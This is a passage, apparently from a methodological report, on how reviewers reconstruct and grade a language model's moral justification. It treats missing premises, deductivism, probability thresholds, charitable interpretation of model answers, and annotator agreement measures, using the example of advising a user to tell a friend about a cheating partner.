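In the cheating example, the model defended telling the friend by citing her wish to know, the house purchase and the user's complicity, and admitted that silence would spare her pain. Suppose the reconstructor writes these claims down and adds a single bridging premise, which could be any of the following:

- (A) People should always tell others what they would want to know.
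- (B) These facts give you a pro tanto reason to tell your friend.
- (C) If these claims are true, you should tell your friend.

Premise A makes the argument valid, but the premise is false. For example, a job candidate would want to know the interview questions in advance, but the interviewer shouldn't tell her. The reviewer would therefore have to call the argument unsound.

Premise B is hard to deny, but it supports only the conclusion that the user has a reason to tell her friend, and the model's conclusion was that she *should*. The reviewer can call the model's argument invalid or accept it as a sound argument for the weaker conclusion. To reach "should", the reconstructor has to add that nothing outweighs the reasons to tell, as in line 15 of the seventeen-line reconstruction.

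Premise C makes the argument valid whatever the reasons are, because it only restates the step from the reasons to the verdict. A reviewer's view of C, and therefore of the argument's soundness, will depend on whether they already accepted that step.

| Added premise | Does "you should tell her" follow? | Is the added premise true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Always tell people what they would want to know | Yes | No | Valid but unsound |
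| (B) These facts are a pro tanto reason to tell her | No, only "you have a reason to tell her" | Very probably | Sound, but for a weaker conclusion |
| (C) If these claims are true, you should tell her | Yes | Only if the reasons are good enough | Depends on whether the reviewer already accepts the step |

Premise A is rather unfair because it uses only one of the model's three reasons. A reconstructor could keep all three and still write a general principle, such as that people should tell a friend something if she would want to know it, is about to make a major commitment because of a false belief about it, and would otherwise remain deceived with their help. The interview example isn't a counterexample to this principle. A critic would need a more specific case, such as a partner who is likely to turn violent when the friend confronts him. So premise A is false, but this shows only that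 one way of completing the argument fails, and a better way may be available.

### Choosing a missing premise

*Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) separates two tasks that other writers tend to conflate. One is to find the argument that somebody intended, and the other is to find out whether the stated reasons could support an acceptable argument for the conclusion. Two requirements are uncontroversial for the second task. The added premise must make the inference valid, or at least stronger, and it must leave the stated reasons with something to contribute. Adding the conclusion "You should tell your friend" as a premise would violate the second requirement, because the conclusion would then follow without the model's reasons.

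Infinitely many premises meet both requirements, and premise C is the weakest one that makes the argument valid. Let R stand for the model's stated claims taken together and V for its verdict, so that C becomes R → V. If some other premise X makes the argument valid, then R and X together entail V, which means that X alone entails R → V. A claim can't be more probable than something it entails, so for every such X:

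P(R → V) ≥ P(X)

Burke points out that if a reconstructor has noticed the entailment and looks for the most plausible premise that makes the argument valid, he will never have grounds for preferring another premise to the bare conditional. Yet hardly any writer on the subject thinks the bare conditional is generally the best choice.

Brun and Betz use the bare conditional only as a first draft. The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who named it the logical minimum, usually replace it with a more informative premise, the pragmatic optimum. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) discusses their example, "Angie is nosy, since she is a real woman." The logical minimum is "If Angie is a real woman, then Angie is nosy", and the pragmatic optimum is "Real women are nosy", which gives a critic something to dispute. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst object that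 the minimum adds nothing, since anyone who offers the argument has already shown that they think the conclusion follows.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst allow that the minimum is sometimes the best available premise, for instance when a speaker supports a view with an elaborate set of reasons that work together. Many moral justifications are like this. It is easy to generalise from a single reason such as "she is a real woman", but much harder to generalise from three reasons and a concession without losing some of them.

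Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, offers a method for generalising an argument's unstated assumption. His example is the argument that the contraceptive Depo-Provera is safe because it is effective. A natural reply is that the Dalkon Shield, another contraceptive, was effective but not safe. That reply would be irrelevant if the argument assumed only "If Depo-Provera is effective, then it is safe." Since the reply seems decisive, Hitchcock infers that the argument assumes something general about contraceptives. To generalise, he takes the conditional about Depo-Provera, finds the expressions that occur more than once, and replaces them with "any" as widely as is plausible.

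To test how general the premise should be, Hitchcock uses the argument that the law should allow marijuana because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. If the reconstructor generalises only over marijuana, the premise is that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal. Nobody could then object that the same reasoning would have supported legalising heroin in the nineteenth century, when opium was legal and no less dangerous. That objection seems fair, so Hitchcock generalises over alcohol too, but only to other substances. If the premise also covered activities, a critic could complain that it would legalise driving without a seat belt, because hang-gliding is legal and at least as dangerous.

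The word "friend" in the cheating example raises the same question. The seventeen-line reconstruction uses principles about what people have reason to tell a friend (choice 10). Broader principles would also cover strangers, and many people would deny having any reason to tell a stranger about her partner's affair. Hitchcock's rule is to widen a principle unless the result would be implausible or the context restricts it. How wide the principle gets therefore depends on what the reconstructor finds plausible, and a reviewer with similar views will tend to approve of the result.

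In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier uses a published moral argument to show why the choice of missing premise matters. In 1970 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that nobody would be shocked by sterilising a woman after her twentieth child, and that the number could then be lowered far enough to control the population. A reconstructor could add a conditional about those two cases alone, the principle that any operation permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one, or the broader principle that *anything* permissible in the extreme case is.

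The broader premises are easy to refute. A surgeon may amputate a leg to save the patient's life, but not to shorten a waiting list. However, Hardin may never have believed either premise. Govier concludes that such a premise is useful to a critic because it is general, but that its generality also makes it doubtful as an interpretation.

*Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* proposes keeping both kinds of premise, with the general principle as a reason for the bare conditional. Suppose Tony says that Max can fly because Max is a bat, and Bob replies that Max's wings are torn. Bob rejects only the conditional "If Max is a bat, then Max can fly" and can still accept that bats can fly. In the cheating example, a reviewer who learned that the partner was violent could likewise keep the principle that friends should be told such things and deny that it settles this case. If the reconstruction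 contained only the principle, the reviewer would have to call the principle false.

Burke's policy is that a reviewer should add a general premise only if he accepts it. Otherwise he should leave the gap and judge the step directly, because a narrower premise may be true even if the broad one is false. A reviewer who followed this policy would make the less dramatic but fairer criticism that the model gave no apparent reason for thinking that the friend's wish to know settles the matter, rather than claim that the model's argument depends on the false premise A.

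### The case for rebuilding every argument as valid

Deductivism is the view that all good arguments are valid, so deductivists who reconstruct other people's arguments add premises until the conclusion follows. In *Deductivism as an interpretive strategy*, Godden separates validity as a standard for judging arguments from the claim that arguers are trying to give valid arguments.

Deductivism is appealing partly because it puts all the doubt in the premises. Govier quotes a textbook by Stephen Thomas that teaches students to add premises until no uncertainty about the inference remains, so that they only have to ask whether the premises are true. The method also allows uncertain premises. Leo Groarke, the main recent defender of deductivism, argues that a valid argument makes its conclusion as certain as its premises.

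In *The Value of Methodological Deductivism in Argument Construction*, Shecaira (2018) borrows one of Groarke's examples, "Jones is a politician, so he is not to be trusted." Groarke supplies the missing premise "No politicians can be trusted," but Shecaira replies that few reasonable speakers would accept such a sweeping claim. He imagines a friend who keeps asking the speaker what he means. The speaker eventually settles on the much narrower claim that nobody can trust a politician who makes optimistic forecasts in an election year about a problem his party has vowed to solve. People can dispute this claim too, but its meaning is clear.

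Shecaira therefore recommends deductivism for writing arguments, but doubts that it describes what the writers meant. He expects it to help people who disagree find the premise they dispute, and to prevent others from agreeing only because the speaker left out an assumption they would have rejected. He doesn't claim that it would produce more agreement. A user could apply his advice to a model by asking it to state a general premise it would defend, though that premise may not be the one behind its original answer.

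### What validity is worth if a conditional is always allowed

Adding the bare conditional makes any argument valid, even Hitchcock's example, "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia." Govier concludes that, for a strict deductivist, all fully reconstructed arguments are equally good logically and differ only in whether their premises are true. A reviewer then learns nothing about the model's reasoning from the fact that a reconstruction is valid. The same applies to GAAR's results wherever the engine adds such a conditional.

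The bare conditional can also make soundness depend entirely on the verdict. In classical logic, an if-then statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Suppose a reviewer accepts the second model's remarks in the promise example, and the reconstructor adds "If concerts come and go and family is the thread that runs through a whole life, you should help your sister." The reviewer must count that premise as true and the argument as sound if they already think the woman should help her sister, but must count the premise as false if they think she should go to the concert. The quality of the reason makes no difference in either case.

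People usually mean something stronger by "if", such as that the reasons support the conclusion. On that reading, the poor justification fails, but the reviewer has to judge the support himself. Burke observes that judging the bare conditional is never easier than judging the original inference. Hitchcock (2017) argues in *Inference Claims* that the bare conditional is true only if an acceptable general principle supports it. If he is right, a reviewer who adds premise C still has to look for a principle like the one about friends and major commitments.

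Adding the conditional doesn't complete the argument either. Govier recalls Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which a tortoise accepts "A and B" and "If A and B, then Z", but won't accept Z until Achilles adds a premise saying that those two claims lead to Z. When Achilles adds it, the tortoise asks for another. At some point, people have to draw an inference without adding a premise that says the inference is allowed. Govier would never count the bare conditional as a missing premise. Levi (1995), in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, regards it as little more than a question-begging assurance that something could fill the gap.

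A careless reconstructor can also hide a real mistake by adding a conditional. In an example from *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?*, a caller tells a boy that he will ring again next year. The boy's father infers that the call is important, because important matters take their time. Trivial matters might take a year too, so the conclusion doesn't follow. But if the reconstructor adds "If important matters take their time, then this is important", the father's argument becomes valid, and its form no longer shows the fallacy.

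Godden objects that a reconstructor is justified in interpreting an argument as an attempt at a valid one only if the arguer is aiming for validity, or ought to be. Govier adds that if an argument was never meant to be valid, refuting a premise needed to make it valid does not count against the original. A model that tells a user "she would want to know" may be offering a consideration in favour of telling, as a sensible friend would. Adding premise A and then refuting it would not show that the consideration was bad.

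*Reconstructive Deductivism and Its Misapplication* (Xie, 2023) rejects some of the standard objections to deductivism but still concludes that even a qualified form of it is not an adequate theory of everyday arguments. That seems right for moral advice, though adding premises can still be useful. If the reconstructor adds a principle with some content, the dispute moves from the inference to a sentence that the reviewer can test against other cases, but a bare conditional is just as hard to judge as the inference was.

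### Changing the conclusion or the facts

In the seventeen-line reconstruction, "should" expresses a moral verdict (choice 1), so the argument needs line 16, which turns the balance of reasons into a duty. A reviewer who believes that some good acts go beyond duty will reject that line and call the argument unsound. If the reconstructor had read "should" as advice about the best thing to do, line 16 would be only the claim that the option with the strongest reasons is the best one. Hardly anyone would object to that, and the verdict on soundness would depend almost entirely on how the reasons weigh against each other.

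The words "and any other reason" in line 15 make as much difference (choice 12). The argument is invalid without them, but with them the reviewer has to judge unstated reasons that perhaps only the user knows, so he may be unable to say whether the premise is true.

Other choices move the doubt between a factual premise and a moral one. Line 4 claims that the friend is buying the house *because* she believes her partner is faithful (choice 4). If she would buy it anyway, line 4 is false. The reconstructor could instead write that she holds the false belief while buying the house, which would be true. But line 7 would then have to cover any false belief a person holds while making a major commitment. That broader premise is doubtful, since nobody has to correct a friend's beliefs about football before she signs a contract.

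"Complicit" works in much the same way. The reconstruction takes it to mean that silence would help the partner deceive the friend (choice 6), and a critic could reply that the partner doesn't need the user's help. If the word means only that the user lets the deception continue, the factual premise is hard to dispute, but the argument then needs the principle that we have a reason to speak up when silence would let a deception continue. A reviewer who checks facts more carefully than principles will favour the looser factual wording in both cases, even though the argument as a whole may be no better.

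Some choices matter less. The reconstructor counts complicity as a further reason for telling the friend, though it may have been only a reply to the point about pain (choice 9). If the reviewer rejects the claim about complicity, he weighs the friend's wish to know and her false belief against her pain on either reading.

### Linked and convergent reasons

The reconstruction treats the friend's wish to know and her false belief about the house purchase as convergent reasons (choice 8). A reconstructor who thinks a wish to know matters only when something important depends on it could link them instead. If the friend is not buying a house, the linked argument fails, while the convergent one loses a reason but may still succeed.

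Suppose a reviewer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claims behind the wish to know and 0.7 to those behind the house purchase, and treats the two as independent. If the reasons are linked, the argument needs both to hold, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they are convergent and either would be enough alone, the argument fails only when both fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.94. A reviewer who accepts arguments with a probability above 0.70 would reject the linked version and accept the convergent one.

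Pro tanto reasons are often not enough on their own. The friend's wish to know might outweigh her pain only with support from the other reasons. In that case, removing the house purchase as a reason could change the verdict even though the reasons are convergent.

A numbered list makes this harder to see, because a sound argument needs all its premises to be true. According to line 15, the reasons in lines 3, 8 and 11 *together* outweigh those on the other side. Line 8 depends on the house purchase, so without it the whole argument is unsound. By weighing the reasons together, line 15 in effect links reasons that the reconstructor meant to keep separate.

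To keep the benefit of convergent reasons, the reconstructor would have to write a separate argument with its own weighing premise, for instance that the wish to know and the complicity outweigh everything on the other side even without the house. That premise is stronger than line 15, and the model never stated it. The argument map avoids this problem only because it leaves out the weighing.

Automated checks can have the same problem. GAAR can keep two separate proofs of the conclusion in one list. If a reviewer applied the strict rule from the peer review study, a false premise in one proof would count against the argument even though the other proof still supports the conclusion.

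### The number of premises

Reconstructors also differ in how finely they divide an argument. GAAR averages about eight premises per argument, and the cheating reconstruction has twelve. Some of the extra premises are needed to connect a general principle to the case. To apply the principle about operations to Hardin's argument, for example, the reconstructor has to state that sterilisation is an operation and that having twenty children is an extreme case.

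Govier shows how much a reconstructor may have to add to a short passage by the historians of science Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield. They argue that Lavoisier helped create modern common sense about matter, so common sense was different in Voltaire's time, and people should therefore be suspicious when it seems obvious that fire is not a substance. Govier tries to make both steps valid without simply adding "if the premise is true, then the conclusion is true" or a generalisation of it. After adding five premises, including one about when sets of common-sense beliefs can be identical, she still isn't sure she has succeeded.

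A longer list of premises gets a lower score when a reviewer multiplies their probabilities. If eight premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁸, about 0.66. For three such premises, it is 0.95³, about 0.86. A reviewer who requires 0.70 for the whole argument would pass the shorter list and fail the longer one, although every premise is equally probable.

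These figures assume that the premises are independent, which they rarely are in moral arguments. The probability that eight premises at 0.95 are all true can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95, depending on how they are related. If the argument is valid, this joint probability is only a lower bound on the probability of the verdict, which could be true for other reasons. A low figure therefore weakens the justification but doesn't show that the user should keep quiet.

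A pass mark for each premise can have the opposite effect. Suppose the reviewer requires every premise to reach 0.70 and gives 0.60 to "Your friend is about to buy a house with her partner because she believes that he is faithful," so the argument fails. Another reconstructor splits the sentence into two claims. The reviewer gives 0.80 to the claim that she is about to buy the house, and 0.75 to the claim that her belief is what makes her willing to buy it with him. If the two are independent, their joint probability is still 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, but each exceeds 0.70, so the argument passes.

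A reconstructor who splits claims finely enough could make almost any argument pass. Ten independent claims with a probability of 0.95 each have about a 0.60 probability of all being true. Merging claims can likewise make a good argument fail. The usual advice to put one claim on each line doesn't settle how small a claim has to be.

Coherent probabilities remove the effect of splitting. The probability of two claims together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given that the first is true:

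P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probabilities of the parts must multiply to 0.60 however the reconstructor divides the sentence about the house, so a reviewer who sets a threshold for the joint probability gets the same answer. Splitting can change the result if the reviewer sets a threshold for each premise instead, because the probabilities are then never combined.

Coherence also explains the difference between eight premises and three. If the three-line version makes the same claims as the eight-line version, each line has to include more, so the lines can't all have a probability of 0.95. They would average about 0.87, and 0.87³ is again about 0.66. If the short version instead leaves claims out, 0.86 is the probability only of the premises it lists, and the remaining doubt is about whether those premises support the conclusion.

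Real reviewers rarely assign coherent probabilities to moral premises, and the strict rule in the peer review study used a pass mark instead, so splitting a weak premise could in principle let an argument pass that would otherwise fail. More premises also give a reviewer more chances to make a mistake. A reviewer who wrongly faults 5% of true premises, and whose mistakes are independent, will reject about 14% of sound arguments with three premises and 34% of those with eight.

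Ryu and colleagues introduced their weighted average partly to prevent one mistaken score from making an argument fail, but splitting a premise can change this average too. In the earlier example, the promise and the principle about keeping promises averaged 3. If the reconstructor had split the promise into three lines, each with a score of 5 and a weight of 1, the average would have been (3 × 5 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 3.8, even though the principle's score would still have been 2.

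The weights are also a problem for moral arguments. Ryu and colleagues give trivially true premises a weight of zero because their reconstructions often include conditionals only to make the argument valid. This is sensible for a technical criticism of a paper, but in a moral justification, a conditional such as premise C may contain the entire moral judgement. A reviewer who gives it a weight of zero because it seems trivially true will average only the facts about the friend, her partner and the house.

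## How charitable should a reviewer be to a model?

When a model's answer allows more than one reading, the reconstructor has to decide how charitably to read it. Critical thinking textbooks usually teach the principle of charity, which tells students to choose a reading that makes the argument strong. Philosophers developed this advice for human authors. They also use the same name for several rules that can conflict.

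How charitable a reviewer should be depends on what he wants to know. To judge whether the model's verdict is defensible, he should build the best case for it that he can. To judge how well the model argued, he should add only what its words and the context clearly support, and record what he added.

### What philosophers mean by charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can understand a speaker at all without charity. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* gives Davidson's example of Kurt, who says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. A listener who knows no German can work out that the words mean "It's raining", but only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather. This assumption allows for occasional mistakes, which the listener may notice after learning more German.

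A reviewer has to make a similar assumption about a model to read "She is about to buy a house" as a sentence about a house, but he doesn't have to believe that the model is conscious. Govier's *A New Approach to Charity* describes how the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the same idea to a chess computer, whose next move people predict by working out what a good move would be. But Davidson's principle only helps the reviewer understand the sentences, not decide which premises to add.

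Michael Scriven's 1976 textbook *Reasoning*, which Johnson quotes at length in *Charity Begins at Home*, gives the classic rule for interpreting arguments. Scriven tells critics to make "the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation". He even lets them reword a passage slightly so that it means what a sensible person would more likely have meant.

In *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity*, Govier objects that "best interpretation" is ambiguous. It could mean a careful reading that attends to irony and context, which nobody disputes. It could mean the best argument among several readings that the text supports equally well, which she later called modest charity. Or it could mean the best argument that can be made from the passage by dropping irrelevant remarks and adding whatever premises help, which she called strong charity. She defends the modest version in *On Adler On Charity*.

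Careful reading already prevents some bad criticisms. Johnson used to give his students a newspaper editorial which joked that you can no more license cats than you can license the wind. Many of them missed the joke and accused the writer of a faulty analogy, objecting that nobody can own the wind.

Strong charity can hide mistakes. In 1981, US senators questioned William French Smith, the nominee for attorney general, about his membership in two clubs that discriminated against women and black people. Smith compared such membership with belonging to the Boy Scouts or the Davis Cup tennis team. A critic could improve his argument by deleting the comparisons, but Smith had relied on them. Johnson calls such editing a whitewash, and Govier agrees.

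In the cheating passage, a reviewer who doubts that silence would make the user complicit might similarly be tempted to leave that claim out. The friend's wish to know and the house purchase might be enough to support the conclusion without it. Leaving it out would improve the argument, but the model would still have given a bad reason.

### What counts as the strongest reading

Even modest charity requires some way to rank the readings of an argument. Govier points out that one reading may have a perfect inference but doubtful premises, while another has acceptable premises but a weaker inference.

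Lewiński's example is "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means somebody who has lied once, the premise is easy to prove but gives little reason for distrust. Reading it as "habitual liar" makes the argument much better, but the speaker then needs more evidence. The reading that makes the premise easiest to defend therefore makes the argument weaker.

Johnson advises critics to add the weakest premise that will link the stated reason to the conclusion, but he notices that a broader premise can be easier to defend. Scriven completed the argument "She's a redhead, so she's probably quick tempered" with the premise that most redheaded women are quick tempered. Johnson thinks it would be easier to defend the premise that most redheads are, because the speaker wouldn't have to explain why hair colour affects only women's tempers.

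The same problem could arise in the cheating reconstruction. A principle about what people have reason to tell their *female* friends would be weaker than one about friends in general, and it would still cover the case. But it would attribute to the model an odd distinction that does not appear in its justification.

### Do the reasons for charity apply to a model?

Scriven's main reason for charity is fairness to the author. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, develops this into a moral duty that other considerations can outweigh. She writes that anyone who argues with another person at least pretends to take that person's reasons seriously. Making no real effort to understand those reasons is therefore deceptive, and it humiliates the other person by denying them equal standing as a reasonable being. It can also harm them, because people suffer when their community doesn't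 value what they say, and they may lose their influence on decisions that affect them.

These arguments depend on the arguer having dignity, or feelings and interests that others can hurt. Philosophers disagree about whether any language model has these, so a reviewer can't take a duty to be charitable for granted. Stevens also limits her argument to people who are arguing with each other, which excludes cases such as reading Hume to find out what he argued. A reviewer grading a saved answer is more like Hume's reader. Her paper *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* explicitly sets aside arguments offered by AI.

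The user may act on the model's advice, and the developer's reputation may depend on the grade, so the reviewer should give both an accurate assessment. A flattering reconstruction of the model's argument would mislead the user, and one weakened to make it easier to refute (a straw man) would be unfair to the developer.

Adler, in *Why Be Charitable?*, bases charity on the search for truth instead. He borrows from the philosopher of science Karl Popper the idea that we learn more from a severe test than from an easy one. If a critic refutes a weak version of an argument, a better version may survive, but if he refutes the strongest version, the whole line of reasoning is probably at fault. This reason for charity doesn't depend on who wrote the argument, so it applies just as well to a model.

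Scriven's practical reason for charity also applies to models. He warns that if a critic attacks a weak version of an argument, the author can easily reformulate it to meet the objections, and a model can do that in seconds.

Govier doubts that finding the truth is usually the point of studying somebody's argument. She imagines an author, Smith, who argues about nuclear arms, and says that reading his argument is an inefficient way to learn about them unless Smith is somebody special. A critic who cares only about the conclusion could discard Smith's reasons and look for better ones. Govier accepts strong charity for that purpose, but thinks critics more often want to know whether the author has given good reasons. Reviewers who test models usually want to know the same about the model's reasons.

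Another reason for charity is that people share most of their background beliefs. Readers of the cheating passage can supply the premise that buying a house is a major commitment, since practically every adult believes it. Models learn from human writing, so it seems safe to assume commonplaces like this one when reading their answers. Attributing a particular moral principle to a model for the same reason is less safe, because people don't all share the same moral principles.

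Evidence about a model can also weaken the presumption that it argues sensibly. *A New Approach to Charity* discusses the work of the philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett, who accept only a moderate rule of charity. Under this rule, interpreters should not call people irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they go wrong.

Researchers sometimes have evidence that could support such an account of a model. For example, the small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested sometimes changed its verdict when they reversed the order of the options. A reviewer who knew this would have less reason to look for a subtle principle behind one of its answers.

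### Finding one's own reasons in the text

A well-meaning reviewer can put his own reasons into a model's answer without noticing. Stevens uses "egocentric charity" for choosing the reading that seems strong from the interpreter's own point of view. "Emic charity", a term she adapts from anthropology, means looking for the reading that shows why the argument seemed strong to the person who made it. She thinks neither is enough alone. Egocentric charity can replace the arguer's reasons, while emic charity can make them understandable without taking them seriously as reasons for anybody else. She recommends combining the two, for instance by first working out the arguer's point of view and then asking what in it the interpreter could accept.

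Emic charity is hard to apply to a model. An interpreter can draw on a person's past experiences, emotional dispositions and moral commitments, but a reviewer often has nothing comparable for a model, which may not have a stable point of view. He is therefore likely to fall back on egocentric charity. *A New Approach to Charity* gives a warning about interpreting other cultures that also applies here: "With too much charity we will seek understanding of others to find only ourselves." A reviewer who believes that friends owe each other honesty, for example, may read that principle into the cheating passage and then give the model a good mark for it.

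### The paradox of charity

Most accounts of charity consider only the person who gives the argument, but arguments often have critics too. Lewiński points out that a reading charitable to one side can be uncharitable to the other, which he calls the paradox of charity.

Suppose a critic objects to the cheating passage on the grounds that the partner has managed to deceive the friend without the user's help. This is a good objection if "complicit" means that the user would be helping him. If it means only that she would be letting him continue, the objection fails, and the critic seems to have attacked a straw man. The reviewer therefore can't choose a reading that is the most charitable to both the model and the critic.

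Lewiński recommends using charity sparingly. Arguers may choose any plausible reading of each other's words. Only an outside analyst should apply the principle of charity, and only when wording and context leave the meaning unclear. The analyst should then favour the arguer in constructive contexts and the critic in critical ones. A reviewer helping the user decide what to do could therefore read "complicit" in the way that suits the model's argument, while one looking for weaknesses before a company releases the model should favour the critic.

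Lewiński also sees little reason to be generous about vagueness. A vague arguer can convey a strong claim and then retreat to a weaker one when challenged. The word "complicit" allows this, because it sounds like an accusation but can be taken to mean only "not intervening". This is a practical risk with models, since the ones Henselmans and colleagues questioned tended to qualify their claims without withdrawing them.

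Demands for charity can also protect an argument from fair criticism. Stevens describes work by the philosopher Claire Lockard on people who answer an objection by telling the critic to be more charitable. These people don't have to show what is wrong with the objection, and the critic has to work out how the argument could still hold. A developer could respond to any criticism of its model in the same way.

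### Keeping a record of what the reviewer added

*Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) treats principles of charity as pragmatic rules for interpreting arguments, not merely moral or epistemic ones. On that view, a reviewer can reasonably use different rules for different tasks.

A reviewer who wants to know whether the user really should tell her friend can drop the claim about complicity if he finds it weak. He can also add the premises that the user has reliable evidence of the affair, that the house purchase would be expensive to reverse, and that telling the friend would not put her in danger. If even this version of the argument fails, the verdict is probably hard to defend, but if it succeeds, the verdict is defensible in any case where those facts hold.

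But the model deserves no credit for the additions. Its answer didn't address how the user knew about the affair or whether the partner might be violent. Govier thinks a critic who supplies the most plausible premises he can find is constructing an argument, not appraising someone else's. Her example is the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A modern reader can add enough premises to his surviving fragments to turn them into interesting arguments that use some of his themes but aren't his.

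To assess the model, the reviewer can write down each premise he is tempted to add and what supports it. Line numbers here refer to the seventeen-line reconstruction.

| Added premise | Support in the passage or context | Attribute it to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is cheating (line 5) | The user said so | Yes, as something the model accepted from the user |
| Buying a house is a major commitment (line 6) | Common knowledge | Yes |
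| A friend's wish to know is a reason to tell her (line 2) | The model gives her wish as a reason | Yes |
| The reasons for telling outweigh her pain (part of line 15) | The model mentions the pain and still says "should" | Yes, but the model gave no argument for it |
| No other reason changes the balance (rest of line 15) | Only the verdict itself | No, record it as a gap |
| The purchase would be expensive to reverse | Perhaps a hint in the remark about the house | Doubtful |
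| The user has reliable evidence of the affair | None | No |
| Telling the friend would not put her in danger | None | No |

The first four additions meet Govier's standard for missing premises, that they be "clearly warranted by the context and the actual wording". With only those added, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, but the reviewer doesn't have to fail the answer for that. The reviewer can report that the answer includes relevant reasons and an acknowledged downside, but no defense of how they were weighed and no check of the facts it relies on.

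Reviewers could disagree about the cost of reversing the purchase. The model presumably mentioned the house because the timing matters, but it didn't explain why. The record at least shows where a generous reviewer and a strict one differ. The square brackets in the original reconstruction mark the premises the reconstructor added, but they don't show how much support each one has.

Automated repair makes the distinction more important. In the prison example, Logic-Explainer's repairs discarded the model's original premises, so a reviewer who graded the final version would give the model credit for the solver's help.

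### Refusing to add anything

Johnson observes that most real arguments leave something unstated. Both the cheating passage and "You promised your sister, so you ought to help her" would fail without added premises. A reviewer who refuses to add any, because he worries about crediting a model with his own work, goes too far.

This policy would reject nearly every ordinary argument, whoever wrote it. It would also treat omitting common knowledge as just as bad as omitting a reason, even though most of the invalid explanations that evaluators examined for Logic-Explainer lacked only a plausible premise.

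Supplying obvious premises may not count as charity. Stevens agrees with Fabio Paglieri, who works on argumentation and cognition, that readers fill such gaps automatically because it saves mental effort. In her view, charity begins only when a reader resists the first interpretation that comes to mind and considers whether the argument might be stronger. By that standard, a reviewer who adds the premise that buying a house is a major commitment isn't being charitable to the model.

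Johnson would reserve the full effort of charitable analysis for fully expressed arguments from serious arguers on serious matters. He complains about spending hours on something its author dashed off in five minutes. Stevens replies that many people argue badly because they can't do better, often through no fault of their own, and that refusing to make an effort for them is humiliating.

Her reply is less persuasive when applied to a model, but Johnson's limit doesn't suit models either. A model can produce polished prose in seconds, so the usual signs of a serious arguer are weak evidence. The cheating passage isn't fully expressed, but the matter is serious for a user who may tell her friend that evening. That gives the reviewer a reason to reconstruct the passage carefully, whatever he thinks he owes the model.

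### Comparing models with people

Unequal charity can distort a comparison between human and model justifications. If a reviewer fills the gaps in a philosopher's argument but not in a model's, the philosopher's better score will partly reflect the reviewer's generosity. Hiding who wrote each text and using the same kind of record for both can reduce this distortion. For example, a reviewer who uses a person's earlier remarks to interpret her argument should also use the model's earlier messages in the conversation.

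Applying the same rule to every text may still favour one side. In the Arguinas dataset, the short entries from a debating handbook left more unstated than ordinary GPT arguments did. A reviewer who added no premises would tend to penalise the handbook more, while one who added them freely would fill in more of the handbook's arguments than of GPT's. Comparing texts of similar length would help.

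We have some evidence about how people treat human arguers by default. In *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first empirical test of the principle. In their first study, 232 people recruited online read six short dialogues, each containing a type of argument that logicians usually class as a fallacy. Some participants rated how convinced they were by each argument, from 0 to 100, and the others rated how convinced a person in the dialogue should be.

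The average ratings were almost the same, at 46.1 for the participants themselves and 47.0 for the other person. In four more dialogues, about whether a made-up medical product worked, the averages were 49.0 and 48.1. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people expect others to draw the same conclusions as they would from the same information, unless they have a reason to think otherwise.

The study doesn't test the kind of charity a reconstructor needs, because participants didn't have to choose between readings or supply a missing premise. The ratings may also have been too coarse to reveal small differences. For three of the six fallacies, participants didn't rate the strong version significantly differently from the weak one. The paper also reports paired statistical tests even though different people gave the two sets of ratings, so its exact measures of support deserve some caution.

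The study had no condition in which participants believed that an AI had written the argument, so it can't show whether they would be equally generous to a model. A direct test would give people the same moral justification under a human's name or a model's and ask them to write out its premises. Researchers could count the premises each group added and have other people judge how plausible they were. Trust ratings alone would not be enough, because readers could reconstruct the same argument under either label and still trust the model less.

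## Do different reconstructors find the same argument?

A reconstructor's choices can change the verdict on a model's justification, so it matters how often competent people make the same choices. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking several people to mark the premises and conclusions in the same text and show how they connect. Trained people agree well about the structure of short, tidy texts, but much less about ordinary prose. There is less evidence about implicit premises, although moral arguments often depend on them. Nobody seems to have asked several people or models to reconstruct the same model-written moral justification independently.

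### What reconstructors can agree about

Two people who reconstruct the cheating passage could compare their results at four levels:

- **Which sentences are premises.** One of them might leave out the remark about sparing the friend pain.
- **Which claims support which.** The friend's wish to know could support the verdict by itself or only together with the house purchase.
- **Which implicit premises to add.** One might write a principle about friends and the other a principle about people in general.
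- **The final verdict.** They might disagree about whether the argument is sound.

At the first two levels, annotators choose from a fixed set of labels, so researchers can count how often the labels match. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct this count for matches expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators each decide whether 20 sentences are premises. Both say yes to the same 10 sentences and no to the same 6. They disagree about the other 4, and each of them says yes to 2 of those. They therefore agree on 16 of 20 sentences, or 0.80. Each annotator says yes 60% of the time, so chance would produce agreement of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

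κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The annotators disagree on 20% of the sentences. Their 40 labels are 24 yeses and 16 noes, so two of them drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × (24/40) × (16/39) ≈ 0.49.

α = 1 − 0.20 / 0.49 ≈ 0.59

The two results are nearly the same here. Alpha is more flexible because it works with missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Other versions of kappa work with more than two annotators.

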